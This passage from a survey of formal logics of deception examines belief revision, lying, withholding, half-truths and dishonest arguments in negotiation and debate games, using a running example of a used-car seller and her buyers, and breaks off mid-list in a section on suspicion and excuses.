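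SE models carry more information than answer sets. The program `p ; q` has the same answer sets, {p} and {q}, as the pair of rules `p ← not q` and `q ← not p`. But if we add `p ← q` and `q ← p` to each, the first program has the answer set {p, q} and the second has none. Their SE models differ even before we add these rules. Programs with the same SE models have the same answer sets whatever rules we add to both.

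To revise P by Q, the operator selects the SE models of Q that are closest to those of P, meaning that the set of atoms on which they differ is minimal under set inclusion. For example, if an agent believes `p` and `q` and then learns `← q`, she keeps `p`. If she learns `← p, q` instead, she concludes that exactly one of the two is true.

When the old and new programs have an SE model in common, this operator combines them. The seller's entire draft shares an SE model with the second buyer's program, so the buyer keeps `accident` and does not buy. Sending him the whole draft would therefore get him to buy under the other operator but not under this one.

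The operators also give different results for the fourth buyer. The model-based operator has no strong negation, so we write `¬serviced` as the atom `unserviced` and send the constraint `← serviced, unserviced` along with the message. Revision then gives the answer set {serviced}. The buyer has given up his old belief and accepted the lie, but he does not conclude that the car is reliable, and he does not buy it.

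The buyer can no longer use his rule `reliable ← serviced`. While he believed that nobody had serviced the car, the rule could never apply, so his program had the same SE models with or without it. The logic-program version of R4 requires an operator to treat programs with the same SE models alike. The operator must therefore revise his program as if it lacked the rule, which leaves him no reason to infer `reliable` from `serviced`. Delgrande's later operator avoids this because it has to satisfy R4 only for the message, not for the program being revised.

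The seller could avoid the problem by telling him a rule he already believed. If she adds `reliable ← serviced` to her message, the closest SE models give him the answer set {serviced, reliable, buy}.

The model-based operator satisfies the adapted versions of R1 to R5 but not R6. *Characterization of Logic Program Revision as an Extension of Propositional Revision* (2015) gives a general method for constructing every operator that satisfies all six. Because these operators all satisfy R4, none can distinguish the fourth buyer from a buyer without the rule.

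### Rejecting the message

All these operators accept the new information whenever it is consistent. Falappa, García and Simari, in *Belief Dynamics and Defeasible Argumentation in Rational Agents*, call such operators prioritised and propose a non-prioritised one. A prioritised operator can first remove whatever implies `¬serviced` and then add `serviced`. Their operator adds the message first, then finds every minimal inconsistent set, which is a set of statements that contradict one another but would be consistent if any one were missing. It must remove at least one statement from each such set, and it may remove part of the message.

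In the fourth buyer's case, the only minimal inconsistent set is {serviced, ¬serviced}, so there are three possible cuts:

| What he removes | What he then believes about servicing | Does he buy? |
|---|---|---|
| `¬serviced` | `serviced` | yes |
| `serviced` | `¬serviced` | no |
| both | nothing | no |

The first two cuts correspond to revising consistently and to rejecting the message. With the third, the lie fails, but the target still loses a belief. The operator uses a separate function, which represents the agent's preferences, to choose among the cuts.

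He can also reject part of a message. If the seller tells him `serviced` and `one_owner`, he can discard the first claim and accept the second, which contradicts nothing.

Falappa and colleagues assume that new information comes with an explanation. Suppose the seller says that she has an invoice and that the invoice means a garage serviced the car:

```
invoice
serviced ← invoice
```

Together with `¬serviced`, these two lines form a minimal inconsistent set. The buyer can give up his old belief, deny that there is an invoice, or accept the invoice but deny that it proves anything, perhaps because it is for a different car. An explanation formally gives him more ways to reject the claim, although in practice a good one usually makes the claim more convincing. The operator can represent this effect only through the function that chooses the cuts.

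A buyer can weaken a rule instead of discarding it. In an example from the same paper, an agent believes that all metals are solid and then hears an explanation of why mercury is liquid at normal pressure. The agent could replace its strict rule with a tentative one, that being a metal is a reason to think something is solid. It can still use this rule for iron.

### Weighing the speaker

An agent can decide which claim to cut by considering who made it. In *Belief Operations for Motivated BDI Agents*, Krümpelmann, Thimm and colleagues (2008) built a system in which agents rank information by the credibility of its source. In their test case, adapted from an Agatha Christie story, a police officer named Alice is investigating the murder of Evelyn. She rates credibility from 0 to 10, giving her own beliefs 10, Evelyn's brother Dave 6, and the suspects Bob and Carl 3 each.

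Carl says he did not meet Evelyn on the Wednesday before the murder, but Dave says he did. Dave is more credible, so his claim blocks Carl's. Alice's own rules then lead her from that meeting to the conclusion that Carl is the murderer. In this system, a conclusion ranks no higher than the weakest positive belief it rests on. Here that belief is Dave's claim, which ranks high enough for the conclusion to override Carl's denial of the murder. Bob also denies being the murderer, and although Alice trusts him no more than Carl, she accepts his denial because nothing contradicts it.

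The fourth buyer can resolve his conflict by scoring each source's credibility. If he gives the previous owner 6 and the seller 3, he keeps `¬serviced`. If he reverses the scores, he believes the seller and buys. When two sources are equally credible, the system gives priority to the more recent message, so he would believe the seller if the seller spoke last.

Somebody who gives the seller a low score can still be deceived if he has heard no other account. The first buyer would believe `serviced` even if he gave her the lowest score on the scale, because nothing in his program contradicts it. The fifth buyer, however, has a rule that stops him from believing her even when he has no evidence against what she says.

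*Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) models this kind of distrust as a step before revision. For each speaker, the listener divides the possible states of the world into groups, and he trusts the speaker to tell states apart only if they are in different groups. When the speaker makes a claim, the listener widens it to include every state in the same group as a state where the claim is true, then revises his beliefs by the widened claim. If all the states are in one group, the widened claim excludes nothing, and his beliefs don't change. If every state has its own group, he trusts the speaker completely, and the result is ordinary AGM revision.

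The method allows a listener to trust a speaker about some subjects and not others. In Hunter's example, a doctor tells a patient that she has a throat infection and that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. The patient had believed that she was healthy and the diamond was real. She trusts the doctor only about health, so she accepts the infection and, according to Hunter, still believes the diamond is real. However, it does not follow from the two-level plausibility ranking he specifies, described earlier, that she would keep believing this. Under that ranking, being ill with a real diamond and being ill with a fake one are equally plausible, so she would lose her opinion about the diamond. She would keep it if states that change fewer of her beliefs ranked as more plausible.

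Putting all the states in one group gives the right result for the fifth buyer, but not quite for the right reason. Hunter's groups represent what a speaker is competent to judge. The seller presumably knows more about her car than anyone else, but the buyer doubts her honesty. Hunter discusses dishonesty only briefly, remarking that a listener who suspects it has little reason to believe any part of a message, and leaves a proper model to later work.

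Van Ditmarsch and colleagues contrast listeners who believe every lie with listeners who believe nothing, and point out that the second group also miss the truth. Suppose the seller feels guilty and tells the fifth buyer about the accident. If the buyer applies the same trust rule to this claim, he does not add `accident` to his program. If a friend he trusts has meanwhile repeated the garage story to him, he believes `serviced`, has nothing that supports `accident`, and buys the car.

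## Intention, false belief and the meaning of success

Three of the five buyers came to believe that a garage had serviced the car, but only one of them bought it. The seller's search on K cannot determine how many buyers she deceived. The program it found entails `buy` but contains nothing about what she intended or what any buyer came to believe because of her.

### A logic with three operators

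In *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, Sakama and colleagues define dishonest acts in a logic called BIC, named after its operators for belief, intention and communication. If s is the speaker and t the target, then

- Bₛφ means that s believes φ
- Iₛφ means that s intends φ
- Cₛₜφ means that s communicates φ to t.

The operators can be nested, so IₛBₜφ means the speaker intends the target to believe φ. As in van Ditmarsch's logic, an agent believes whatever is true in every situation compatible with her beliefs. Intention and communication have their own sets of compatible situations.

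Agents in BIC cannot believe, intend or communicate a contradiction. The seller therefore cannot tell one buyer both `serviced` and `¬serviced`, whereas a logic program needs a separate consistency condition to rule this out. Agents are also aware of their own beliefs, intentions and messages, so an agent who lies believes that she is lying. They also believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, which the authors acknowledge is unrealistic.

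Until now a lie has been an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. BIC adds an intention:

LIE(σ) = Cₛₜσ ∧ Bₛ¬σ ∧ IₛBₜσ

This excludes jokes and metaphors, but also some statements that look like lies. Suppose a crime boss discovers that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and tells the agent that the organisation has no informants. The agent is an informant himself, so the boss can't intend him to believe this, only to believe that the boss believes it. A second definition, also based on the work of the philosopher James Mahon, covers this case by replacing IₛBₜσ with IₛBₜBₛσ.

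Researchers disagree about this second kind of intention. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, criticizes an earlier definition by Barry O'Neill for using it, because the speaker need not want the target to believe the statement itself. The crime boss example is a good reason to accept this kind of intention anyway. Marsili (2017) goes further, arguing in a doctoral thesis that a lie requires only an insincere assertion, not an intention to deceive.

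Withholding has a definition of the same form:

WI(σ) = ¬Cₛₜσ ∧ Bₛσ ∧ Iₛ¬Bₜσ

A speaker withholds σ when she believes it, does not communicate it, and intends the target not to believe it. By this definition, every liar also withholds the negation of her claim, so the seller who claims `serviced` withholds `¬serviced`. Concealing, unlike withholding, involves doing something to hide the information. The seller withholds the accident by not mentioning it, and conceals it if she paints over the damage.

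According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, lying usually requires a statement, but silence can be a lie if people have agreed beforehand what it will mean. If the seller says, "You'll hear from me by Friday if the car has ever been in an accident," she can then lie about an accident by staying silent through Friday.

### Lies told for a purpose

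The seller wants the buyer to believe `serviced` only because it leads to `buy`. Sakama and colleagues call this a lie with an objective. The speaker lies about σ with the objective φ if she

- intends the target to believe φ
- does not believe that he already does
- believes that he believes σ ⊃ φ ("if σ, then φ")
- believes σ to be false, and communicates it.

A deceiver need not care whether the listener believes σ. In one example, a woman tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She doesn't care whether he believes this, as long as he concludes that she can't talk.

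The definition can exclude lies told by confident liars. Suppose the seller is sure that the buyer believes her as she speaks. She also thinks he believes that a serviced car is worth buying, so she must conclude that he believes `buy`. That violates the second condition, so her lie does not count as a lie with an objective. This happens because BIC cannot separate what the buyer believed before the message from what he believed after it. The authors note that a temporal or dynamic logic would better describe changes in the hearer's beliefs.

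### From a dishonest act to a deceived target

All these definitions concern the speaker. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, whereas Sakama and colleagues describe deception as causing another person to have a false belief. To express this, they add a causal connective: p ⇒ q means that q is a consequence of p, and it can be true only if p and q both are. Deception by lying is then

LIE(σ) ⇒ Bₜσ

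and deception by withholding is WI(σ) ⇒ Bₜ¬σ.

Without a causal connective, O'Neill's definition of deception was too broad. It required only that the speaker believe σ to be false and intend the target to believe it, and that the target believe it. A seller would therefore count as deceiving a buyer who believed the garage story because a neighbour had told him, even if she never spoke to him.

Neither formula quite matches the informal description. The formula for lying doesn't require σ to be false. If a previous owner had the car serviced and the seller doesn't know it, her lie gives the buyer a true belief. This is deception under the formula but not under the description, at least as far as servicing is concerned. (The buyer may also believe, wrongly, that she was being honest.) Adding ¬σ to the formula would fix this mismatch.

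The formula for withholding has a different problem, because it requires the target to believe the negation of what the speaker withheld. The first buyer has no belief about an accident either way, so under the formula the seller's silence did not deceive him. The silence would count as deception if the buyer also had the rule `¬accident ← not accident`, which turns a lack of information about an accident into a belief that there was none.

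### Commission and omission

An older classification fits the first buyer better. *The intent to deceive* (Chisholm and Feehan, 1977) distinguishes deception by commission, in which the deceiver helps cause the target's error, from deception by omission, in which she allows it. Either can affect the target's beliefs in four ways, which gives eight types. The examples here use the car.

| Effect on the target | Commission | Omission |
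|---|---|---|
| He gains a false belief | The seller tells him that a garage serviced the car. | A neighbour tells him so, and the seller lets it pass. |
| He keeps a false belief | He already thinks so, and she confirms it when he begins to doubt. | He mentions it, and she doesn't correct him. |
| He loses a true belief | She persuades him that the accident happened to another car. | He decides this for himself, and she says nothing. |
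| He fails to gain a true belief | She parks the car with its damaged side against a wall. | She doesn't mention the accident. |

The first buyer belongs in the bottom right-hand cell because he never acquires the true belief that there was an accident, and the seller allows this. He does not have to believe `¬accident`.

In *The Many Faces of Deception*, Sakama and Caminada (2010) formally define both kinds using Ingmar Pörn's logic of action and belief, which has an operator for an agent's bringing something about. They describe deception as a form of reasoning about causes that is inherently nonmonotonic. The car example suggests why, since we might expect the buyer to believe the garage story because the seller told it, but we would withdraw that conclusion on learning that he distrusts her.

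Extended abduction cannot represent half of the cases in the table, because it is a search for changes to a program. If the buyer keeps a false belief or fails to gain a true one, his program does not change. The seller has still affected what he believes, but we can see this only by comparing his program with the one he would have had if she had acted differently.

### True statements that mislead

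In later work, Sakama distinguished four types of deception by what the speaker says and believes: lying, bluffing, truthful telling and omission. The garage story is an example of lying. If the seller calls the car reliable without having a view on whether it is, and the buyer wrongly believes her, she deceives by bluffing, which is close to bullshit as described in earlier sections. Her silence about the accident is omission. Truthful telling needs a new example because the search on K never produced it.

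Suppose the seller has a second car, with new tyres and a failing gearbox. Her beliefs about it are

```
new_tyres
¬reliable
```

and the buyer's program is

```
buy ← reliable
reliable ← new_tyres
```

She says, "It has new tyres." He adds `new_tyres`, and his answer set becomes {new_tyres, reliable, buy}. Her statement is in her own belief set, so it is neither a lie nor bullshit, and a search for disinformation among her assertions finds nothing. The buyer now believes the car is reliable, which she believes is false.

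The seller can't find a way to make `buy` follow by searching her own program, because it has no rule that leads to `buy`. If she copied the buyer's rules into it, the program would derive `reliable` from `new_tyres` and contradict `¬reliable`. A search could repair the contradiction by removing `¬reliable`, which gives exactly the answer set she wants the buyer to have. But `new_tyres` was already in her program, so the repair adds no fact that she could tell him.

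The search has to run on the target's program, or on the deceiver's best guess at it. Here, it gives E = {new_tyres}, with nothing to remove. The deceiver's own program is still needed to classify the result. Checking the message alone is not enough, so we have to compute the buyer's new answer set and compare every new conclusion in it with the deceiver's beliefs. `new_tyres` agrees with those beliefs, but `reliable` does not.

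Sakama and colleagues call such a statement a half-truth. In their example, John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent position at a company. She infers that he will have a stable income. He knows that the company is nearly bankrupt, and doesn't mention it. The formal definition, HT(σ, δ), requires the speaker to

- communicate σ sincerely and intend the target to believe it
- believe that the target believes σ ⊃ δ, but not that he already believes δ
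- believe that δ is false, and not communicate this
- intend the target to believe δ.

With `new_tyres` as σ and `reliable` as δ, the seller meets these conditions, provided she isn't yet sure her message has worked. She also withholds `¬reliable`, since every half-truth involves withholding the negation of the false conclusion.

BIC can describe this situation without contradiction because "the seller believes `¬reliable`" and "the seller believes that the buyer believes `new_tyres` ⊃ `reliable`" are separate statements. But if the seller has never looked at the gearbox and has no view about reliability, the example falls outside the definition, because she does not believe that δ is false. BIC then classifies her statement as sincere, even though she still offers the tyres as if they proved something and still wants the buyer to draw the conclusion.

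Under the paper's maxims, agents should prefer half-truths as the least bad form of dishonesty, followed by withholding information, then bullshit, then lies. A lawyer might be willing to tell half-truths and withhold evidence but not to bullshit or lie, so catching her in a half-truth would not show that she is also a liar.

The formal versions of these maxims also have the problem of the confident liar. Each one applies when the speaker believes that a dishonest act would make the target believe φ. Since she is aware of her own act, she must then believe that he believes φ, which the definition of the act forbids. In BIC as it stands, she can't tell a lie with an objective if she believes it will work, whether or not a half-truth would also have worked. The maxims add nothing until the logic can distinguish beliefs before the act from beliefs after it, as Sakama's later logic does by attaching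 times to beliefs.

### Whether deceiving requires success

Mahon says that philosophers agree that "deceive" is a success verb, so one person deceives another only if the other ends up with the relevant belief. In a supporting example from Heidenreich, an estate agent lies about the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who is a skilled carpenter and can see for himself. The carpenter would say that the agent lied to him, but it would be odd for him to say that the agent deceived him. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues likewise count a deceit as successful only if the addressee believes the lie afterwards.

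Firozabadi and colleagues, whose work Sakama and colleagues review, use the word more broadly. In their study of fraud in trade procedures, they call an agent deceptive even when its attempt fails. This makes practical sense, because a trader choosing partners can learn about a seller's character from a failed lie as well as from a successful one.

I don't think much hangs on the word once both ideas have names.

 

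Sakama and colleagues call failed attempts to deceive "attempted deception", and Firozabadi and colleagues use separate operators for attempting something and bringing it about. In these terms, the seller attempted to deceive all five buyers and succeeded with the first three. Whether he deceived the fourth depends on how that buyer resolved the conflict with what the previous owner had told him.

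The count also depends on which belief we ask about. The second and third buyers believed the garage story, so she deceived them about servicing, but neither bought the car. A search with the goal `buy` would count both as failures.

### Whether deceiving requires intent

Most of the philosophers Heidenreich reviews think deception must be intentional, and honest mistakes are the best argument for their view. If the seller sincerely repeats a previous owner's false claim that a garage serviced the car, she causes a false belief, but few people would say she deceived anyone. *Functional Analysis of Human Deception* makes this point against the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that he deceived his son when he misled him by mistake. Mele's conclusion follows only if deceiving is the same as causing a false belief, but people also cause false beliefs by misperceiving or miscalculating.

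The same article allows for deception that is unintentional but not accidental. A possible example is a seller who advertises a car's new tyres because buyers like to know about them. She foresees that some buyers will wrongly infer that the car is reliable, and she leaves the advertisement as it is, but she isn't trying to make them believe this. It seems wrong to call the resulting deception accidental.

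Jonathan Adler and others reject the requirement that deception be intentional. Their case is strongest where intentions are doubtful or absent. Sakama and colleagues remark that non-human animals often deceive one another as a result of natural selection, and they cite robots that learned to conceal information about food from their competitors. Yet each of their formulas for deception includes an intention about what the target believes, so we would have to decide whether a robot has such intentions before we could say that it deceived a rival, even if we knew exactly how its signals had misled the other robot.

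Dropping intent, however, can make it hard to tell a lie from an ambiguous signal. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, considers signalling games, in which a signal's meaning is simply how it changes the receiver's probabilities. Suppose somebody says "dog" while pointing to a dog four times out of five and to a tree the fifth time. We could say that he lies one time in five, or that "dog" means "probably a dog, but possibly a tree". The pattern of signals seems to favour the second reading, and a receiver who has learned the pattern holds no false belief.

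Sakama's later account doesn't require intent and treats intentional deception as a special case. It also includes indirect deception, in which false information passes from one person to another. If the first buyer sincerely tells his wife that a garage serviced the car, she forms a false belief even though he didn't mean to mislead her. The seller did intend to mislead somebody, but may not know that the buyer has a wife.

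### What a plain program leaves out

K has no notation for intention. The constraint `← not buy` requires a sale but doesn't record why anyone wants one. A screenwriter who needed a scene in which the car sells could run the same search and get the same altered program without intending to deceive anyone.

K also can't express the crime boss's aim, which concerns what the agent believes about the boss's beliefs. It can't distinguish a buyer who believes the garage story because the seller told him from one who already believed it.

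Some of this is a limitation of K rather than of logic programs in general. *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts* encodes how speech acts, belief states and the truth of sentences affect one another, and translates the result into logic programs. We can do something similar for the second car by writing `bel(X)` for "the buyer believes X" and `told(X)` for "the seller told him X":

```
new_tyres
¬reliable
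bel(new_tyres) ← told(new_tyres)
bel(reliable) ← bel(new_tyres)
bel(buy) ← bel(reliable)
```

If `told(new_tyres)` is a hypothesis, adding it makes `bel(buy)` follow. The program stays consistent because `¬reliable` and `bel(reliable)` do not contradict each other. The search now yields something to say instead of something to believe, and the seller's own beliefs do not change.

The program treats `bel(reliable)` as an ordinary atom, so anything we want to follow from a belief needs its own rule. We could add `intends(bel(buy))` as another atom, but it would be only a label until we wrote rules connecting it to what the seller does. In BIC, the axioms provide such connections for every sentence.

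BIC is weaker at representing a buyer who changes his mind. Sakama and colleagues say that combining a half-truth with another sincere statement need not give a half-truth, because the target may no longer draw the false conclusion. This is sensible, but their definitions imply the opposite when the speaker intends him to believe both statements. A target who believes `new_tyres` ⊃ `reliable` must also believe (`new_tyres` ∧ `old_engine`) ⊃ `reliable`, and the other conditions carry over as well. A program can represent the buyer they had in mind:

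```
bel(reliable) ← bel(new_tyres), not bel(old_engine)
```

If the seller tells this buyer about the tyres and the buyer then learns the engine's age, he stops believing the car is reliable.

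## Negotiation and debate, where the target can answer

Unlike the five buyers who heard the garage story, a real buyer can reply to the seller by haggling, asking questions or accusing her of hiding something. Her answers then have to fit what she has already told him. Sakama and colleagues model such an exchange in their camera negotiation.

### The camera seller and his customer

The seller stocks two cameras. He knows nothing about the quality of camera A, from maker C, and he believes that camera B, from maker D, is poor. In simplified form, and with longer names than the paper uses, his program is

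```
sale ← camera_a, price
sale ← camera_b, price
← not sale
maker_c ← camera_a
maker_d ← camera_b
¬good_b ← camera_b
bargain ← camera_b
camera_a
camera_b
```

Here `price` stands for any price he would take: `high` or `low` for camera A, and `high`, `low` or `lowest` for camera B. Further constraints stop two prices from holding at once. His hypotheses are his pricing rules and some guesses about the customer:

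```
high
low ← student
low ← bargain, cash
lowest ← mailing, cash
student
cash
mailing
```

Anyone can pay the high price, but the lowest price requires paying in cash and joining the shop's mailing list. The seller might lie by saying `good_b` or bullshit by saying `good_a`. Because he might lie about camera B, his rule that it is poor is optional.

The customer's program is shorter:

```
purchase ← camera_a, good_a, price
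purchase ← camera_b, good_b, price
← not purchase
← high
¬student
cash
```

For the buyer, `price` means `low` or `lowest`. Her hypotheses let her pay `low` only for maker C's camera, but `lowest` for either camera. She may also assume that the seller has a given camera, that it is good, and who made it. Her only possible disinformation is `mailing`, which counts as bullshit because she might pretend to join the mailing list but does not care about it.

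### Proposals and replies

A proposal consists of a goal G, assumptions S and conditions R. To make one, an agent adds to its program a constraint that G must hold, then finds a belief set M that satisfies it. M is the proposal's support. S must contain everything in M that the agent is assuming about the other side. R can be any selection from the rest of M, so the agent chooses how much else to reveal.

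The other agent tests the proposal by adding the same goal to its own program. There are three possible results:

- The proposal is acceptable if the receiver has a belief set that includes everything in S, and R covers everything that this belief set assumes about the proposer.
- It is rejectable if the receiver has no belief set that achieves the goal.
- Otherwise it is negotiable.

The test for rejection uses only the goal and the receiver's program, so this customer will reject the high price whatever the seller tells her about the cameras, including any lie about their quality.

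The full negotiation takes seven moves:

| Move | Goal | Assumptions about the other side | Conditions revealed | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, customer | `low` | `camera_a`, `good_a`, `maker_c` | none | none |
| 2, seller | `low` | `student` | `camera_a`, `good_a`, `maker_c` | bullshit: `good_a` |
| 3, customer | `low` | `camera_a`, `good_a`, `maker_c` | `¬student` | none |
| 4, seller | `low` | `cash` | `camera_b`, `maker_d`, `good_b` | lie: `good_b` |
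| 5, customer | `lowest` | `camera_b`, `maker_d`, `good_b` | `cash` | none |
| 6, seller | `lowest` | `cash`, `mailing` | `camera_b`, `maker_d`, `good_b` | the same lie |
| 7, customer | accepts | | | bullshit: `mailing` |

Each of the first five moves is negotiable. The seller cannot accept the first because he needs a reason for a discount and the customer has given none. He guesses that she is a student, which she denies. He then offers camera B at the low price for cash. She cannot accept because she would pay the low price only for maker C's camera, and his conditions do not mention maker C. She therefore changes her goal to the lowest price. He can grant that only to people on the mailing list, so he changes his goal too and adds `mailing` to his assumptions. She accepts with a belief set that contains `mailing`.

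The lie in move 4 was unnecessary. In the seller's program, `bargain` follows from having camera B in stock, whichever camera he sells, so a cash customer also qualifies for the low price on camera A. Later in their paper, Sakama and colleagues use this offer, camera A at the low price for cash, as an example of a proposal the customer can accept. The offer requires only the bullshit about camera A, and the seller would have earned the low price instead of the lowest. Sakama and colleagues probably meant the discount to apply only to camera B, but the program doesn't tie prices to cameras.

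However, these two agents cannot reach any agreement unless the seller lies or bullshits. To derive `purchase`, the customer has to assume that one of the cameras is good. Under the acceptance test, she can assume this only if the seller has told her so, and he can't honestly say it about either camera. If she makes the offer instead, her assumptions include the claim that the camera is good, and he can accept only with a belief set that contains the same claim.

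### What makes a proposal deceptive

Sakama and colleagues call a proposal deceptive if its support contains a lie, unreliable if its support contains bullshit, and honest if it contains neither. These labels depend only on the sender's belief set, but acceptance depends on the receiver's program, so the receiver may reject a deceptive proposal. For example, if the seller offers camera B at the high price and calls it good, the offer is deceptive, but the customer rejects it because of the price.

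A proposal can also be deceptive if the lie is never stated. For example, the seller can offer camera B to a student at the low price, with `camera_b` as the only condition. One belief set that supports this offer contains `¬good_b`, which makes the offer honest, while another contains `good_b` instead, which makes it deceptive. Since the seller can leave `good_b` out of R, the student receives the same three sets in either case and could not tell the offers apart even if she knew everything about cameras.

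The customer's bullshit in move 7 is unstated too. A formal acceptance contains no literals, so `mailing` appears only in the belief set behind it. But in the dialogue the model represents, she tells the seller she would like to join the list.

In this negotiation, the lie has to appear in R to affect the customer. If the seller had left `good_b` out of move 6, the customer could not have assumed it, and without it she has no reason to buy camera B.

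### Strategies

A strategy is a function that determines the next response from the latest proposal and the negotiation so far. Sakama and colleagues define an observant strategy as one that never gives the same response twice to the same proposal. An agent has only finitely many possible responses, so a negotiation must end if at least one side is observant, though it may end in a rejection.

An agent with a deliberate strategy uses the most preferred belief set that supports some response, so it lies or bullshits only when it has no alternative. A deliberate seller would answer move 1 with the same offer as in move 2, but without `good_a`. Because he can always respond with some honest offer, he never praises a camera, and this customer never buys one. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that agents who combine the two strategies may accept worse outcomes than they could have got through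 disinformation, or reject a proposal that they could have improved by lying.

An observant agent has to remember the whole negotiation. As an alternative, the paper offers conscious responses, in which an agent corrects the other side's wrong assumptions and takes into account what the other side has revealed. In move 3, for example, the customer corrects the guess that she is a student. Adaptive agents also add what they hear about the other side to their programs, and a negotiation between two adaptive agents always ends.

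The seller's job is harder if the customer is adaptive, because she remembers what she has learned. After move 2, her program contains `camera_a`, `good_a` and `maker_c` as facts, so all of her belief sets contain them. She can't accept the offer in move 6, which mentions only camera B, because R has to cover everything on her list of assumptions, including what she has already learned. To close the sale, the seller would have to repeat his claims about camera A alongside those about camera B. This test is stricter than a human customer's would be, but it forces him to stand by the bullshit in move 2 while he tells the lie in move 6.

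The customer never asks whether camera B is good. Sakama and colleagues implemented their framework but left the detection of disinformation for future work.

### Debate games

In a debate, the listener can do more than accept or decline. Sakama's *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (2013) describes a game in which two players take turns making claims from their own logic programs, and a player who cannot answer loses.

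A claim consists of an argument, a list of rules that support one another. If a rule's body contains a literal without `not`, a later rule must have that literal as its head. The rules' heads are the argument's conclusions, and the `not` literals in their bodies are its assumptions. One argument can attack another in two ways. It undercuts the other if it concludes something that the other assumes to be absent, as `accident` undercuts an argument that relies on `not accident`. It rebuts the other if it concludes the opposite of one of its conclusions. An undercut always defeats the argument it attacks, but a rebuttal does so only if that argument does not undercut the rebutting one.

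Each player keeps its own program P separate from O, the set of rules it has heard from its opponent. When the opponent makes an argument, the player adds that argument's rules to O. It also drops any rule in P that the argument undercuts, unless it can build an argument that defeats the opponent's. Suppose a player believes `p ← not q` and `r`. If the opponent argues `q ← not r`, the player keeps its rule for `p`, because `r` defeats the opponent's argument. If the opponent asserts `q` as a fact, the player drops the rule for `p`.

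Sakama illustrates the game with a trial. The prosecutor's program is

```
guilty ← suspect, motive
evidence ← witness, not ¬credible
suspect
motive
witness
```

and the defence's program is

```
¬guilty ← suspect, not evidence
¬credible ← witness, dark
suspect
dark
```

The prosecutor argues that the suspect is guilty because he had a motive. The defence replies that he is not guilty because there is no evidence. The prosecutor then produces an eyewitness, which undercuts the assumption `not evidence`. The defence answers that the testimony is not credible because it was dark. The defence could not have made this argument at the start, because its own program has no witness until the prosecutor mentions one.

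The prosecutor has no honest reply, so the defence wins. But suppose that the prosecutor's program has three more lines:

```
¬dark ← light, not broken
light
broken
```

He can now argue that it was not dark, because the witness saw the suspect under the light outside the victim's apartment. He knows that the light was broken. His program does not support `¬dark`, and he makes the claim only because he would otherwise lose.

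### Degrees of dishonesty in a debate

Sakama sorts claims into five grades by how their conclusions relate to the answer sets of the player's own program, possibly combined with rules from the opponent. To compare the grades, we keep the claim fixed and change the player's program. In each row, the player claims `p` because `q` does not hold.

| Grade | The player's program | What is wrong with the claim |
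|---|---|---|
| credible | `p ← not q` | nothing |
| misleading | `p ← not q`, `p ← q`, `q` | `p` holds, but for a different reason |
| incredible | `p ← not q`, `q ← not p` | `p` holds in only one of two answer sets |
| incorrect | `p ← not q`, `q` | `p` does not hold, though it contradicts nothing the player believes |
| false | `p ← not q`, `q`, `¬p` | `p` contradicts what the player believes |

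An honest player makes only credible claims. Misleading claims never help anyone win, since the player could have reached the same conclusion with a credible argument. Sakama recommends that a player with no credible reply try incredible claims first, then incorrect ones, then false ones. The prosecutor's claim about the light is incorrect, because he has no belief about whether it was dark. An incorrect claim resembles bullshit, but the grade doesn't show that he knows his assumption `not broken` is wrong.

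Players in this game cannot invent facts. They must build their arguments from rules in their own programs or rules the opponent has given them, so they can be dishonest only by assuming that something is absent. The car seller could not tell her garage story here, since K contains no rule that supports `serviced`. If a garage had serviced the car, though, she could argue for `buy` from `serviced` and the assumption `not accident`, which contradicts her own belief. The buyer can undercut this argument with the fact `accident`, leaving her no reply, but only if he knows about the accident.

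This restriction explains one of Sakama's results, that every claim is credible if neither player's program contains `not`. Without `not`, an argument has no assumptions, so whatever it concludes also follows from the program. His other result is that an honest player wins if its program contains the opponent's whole program and something more, so such a player has no reason to be dishonest. This condition rarely holds between people. A car seller usually knows more about the car than the buyer does, but the buyer has his own beliefs about money and garages.

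### Detecting a dishonest argument

In an earlier paper on the same subject, *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (2012), Sakama discusses how one player can detect the other's dishonest arguments. Detection is hard because a claim's credibility is defined in terms of the speaker's program, and the opponent sees only the parts that come up in the debate.

We can derive one test for dishonest arguments from the definitions of the logic-program version of the game. An argument can undercut only a rule that contains `not`, so players never have to drop facts. If a player asserts a fact that the opponent did not supply, that fact is in the player's own program and stays there, so the player cannot later make a credible claim that assumes the fact is absent. Suppose the prosecutor had said earlier that the light was broken, to explain why a neighbour saw nothing. The defence could then show that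 the prosecutor's argument about the light is dishonest, without knowing anything else he believes.

Even without such a slip, a dishonest argument gives the opponent something to investigate. By arguing that it was not dark, the prosecutor reveals the rule `¬dark ← light, not broken`. The defence now knows that a broken light would defeat the argument and can send somebody to check the light.

### Suspicion and excuses

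Takahashi and Yokohama consider the listener's side of deception in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*. They point out that Sakama's model has no procedure for accusing someone of a lie or for answering the accusation. In their model, deception means making an argument while hiding something that defeats it, so the definition covers withholding information but not lies or bullshit.

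They use abstract argumentation, which records only which arguments attack which others. An agent accepts an argument if it rejects all of that argument's attackers, and rejects it if it accepts at least one of them. Otherwise the agent is undecided. Each agent has one network of its own arguments and another of the arguments it predicts the other agent has.

An argument is dishonest if the speaker does not accept it in her own network, and suspicious if she would not accept it in the listener's prediction of that network. The listener can therefore suspect an honest argument or miss a dishonest one. If a car buyer has heard about the accident but has no idea whether the seller knows about it, he can still raise it as an objection. He can accuse her of hiding it only if he thinks she knows.

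A listener who finds an argument suspicious can name the argument he thinks the speaker is hiding. The speaker must immediately give an excuse, which is an argument that attacks the one he named. If she has no excuse, the model treats her as dishonest, whether or not she was.

In their example, Alice wants Bob to apply to the same laboratory as her. She tells him that Professor Charlie is generous. Bob replies that she knows Charlie is strict, and also knows that Bob dislikes strict professors. Takahashi and Yokohama compare three ways the dialogue could continue:

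- Alice says that Charlie can't be strict, because she got an excellent grade for a mediocre report. Bob answers that some students failed, and she has no excuse.
- Alice admits that Charlie is strict but says that he can help with Bob's promotion. This clears the suspicion.
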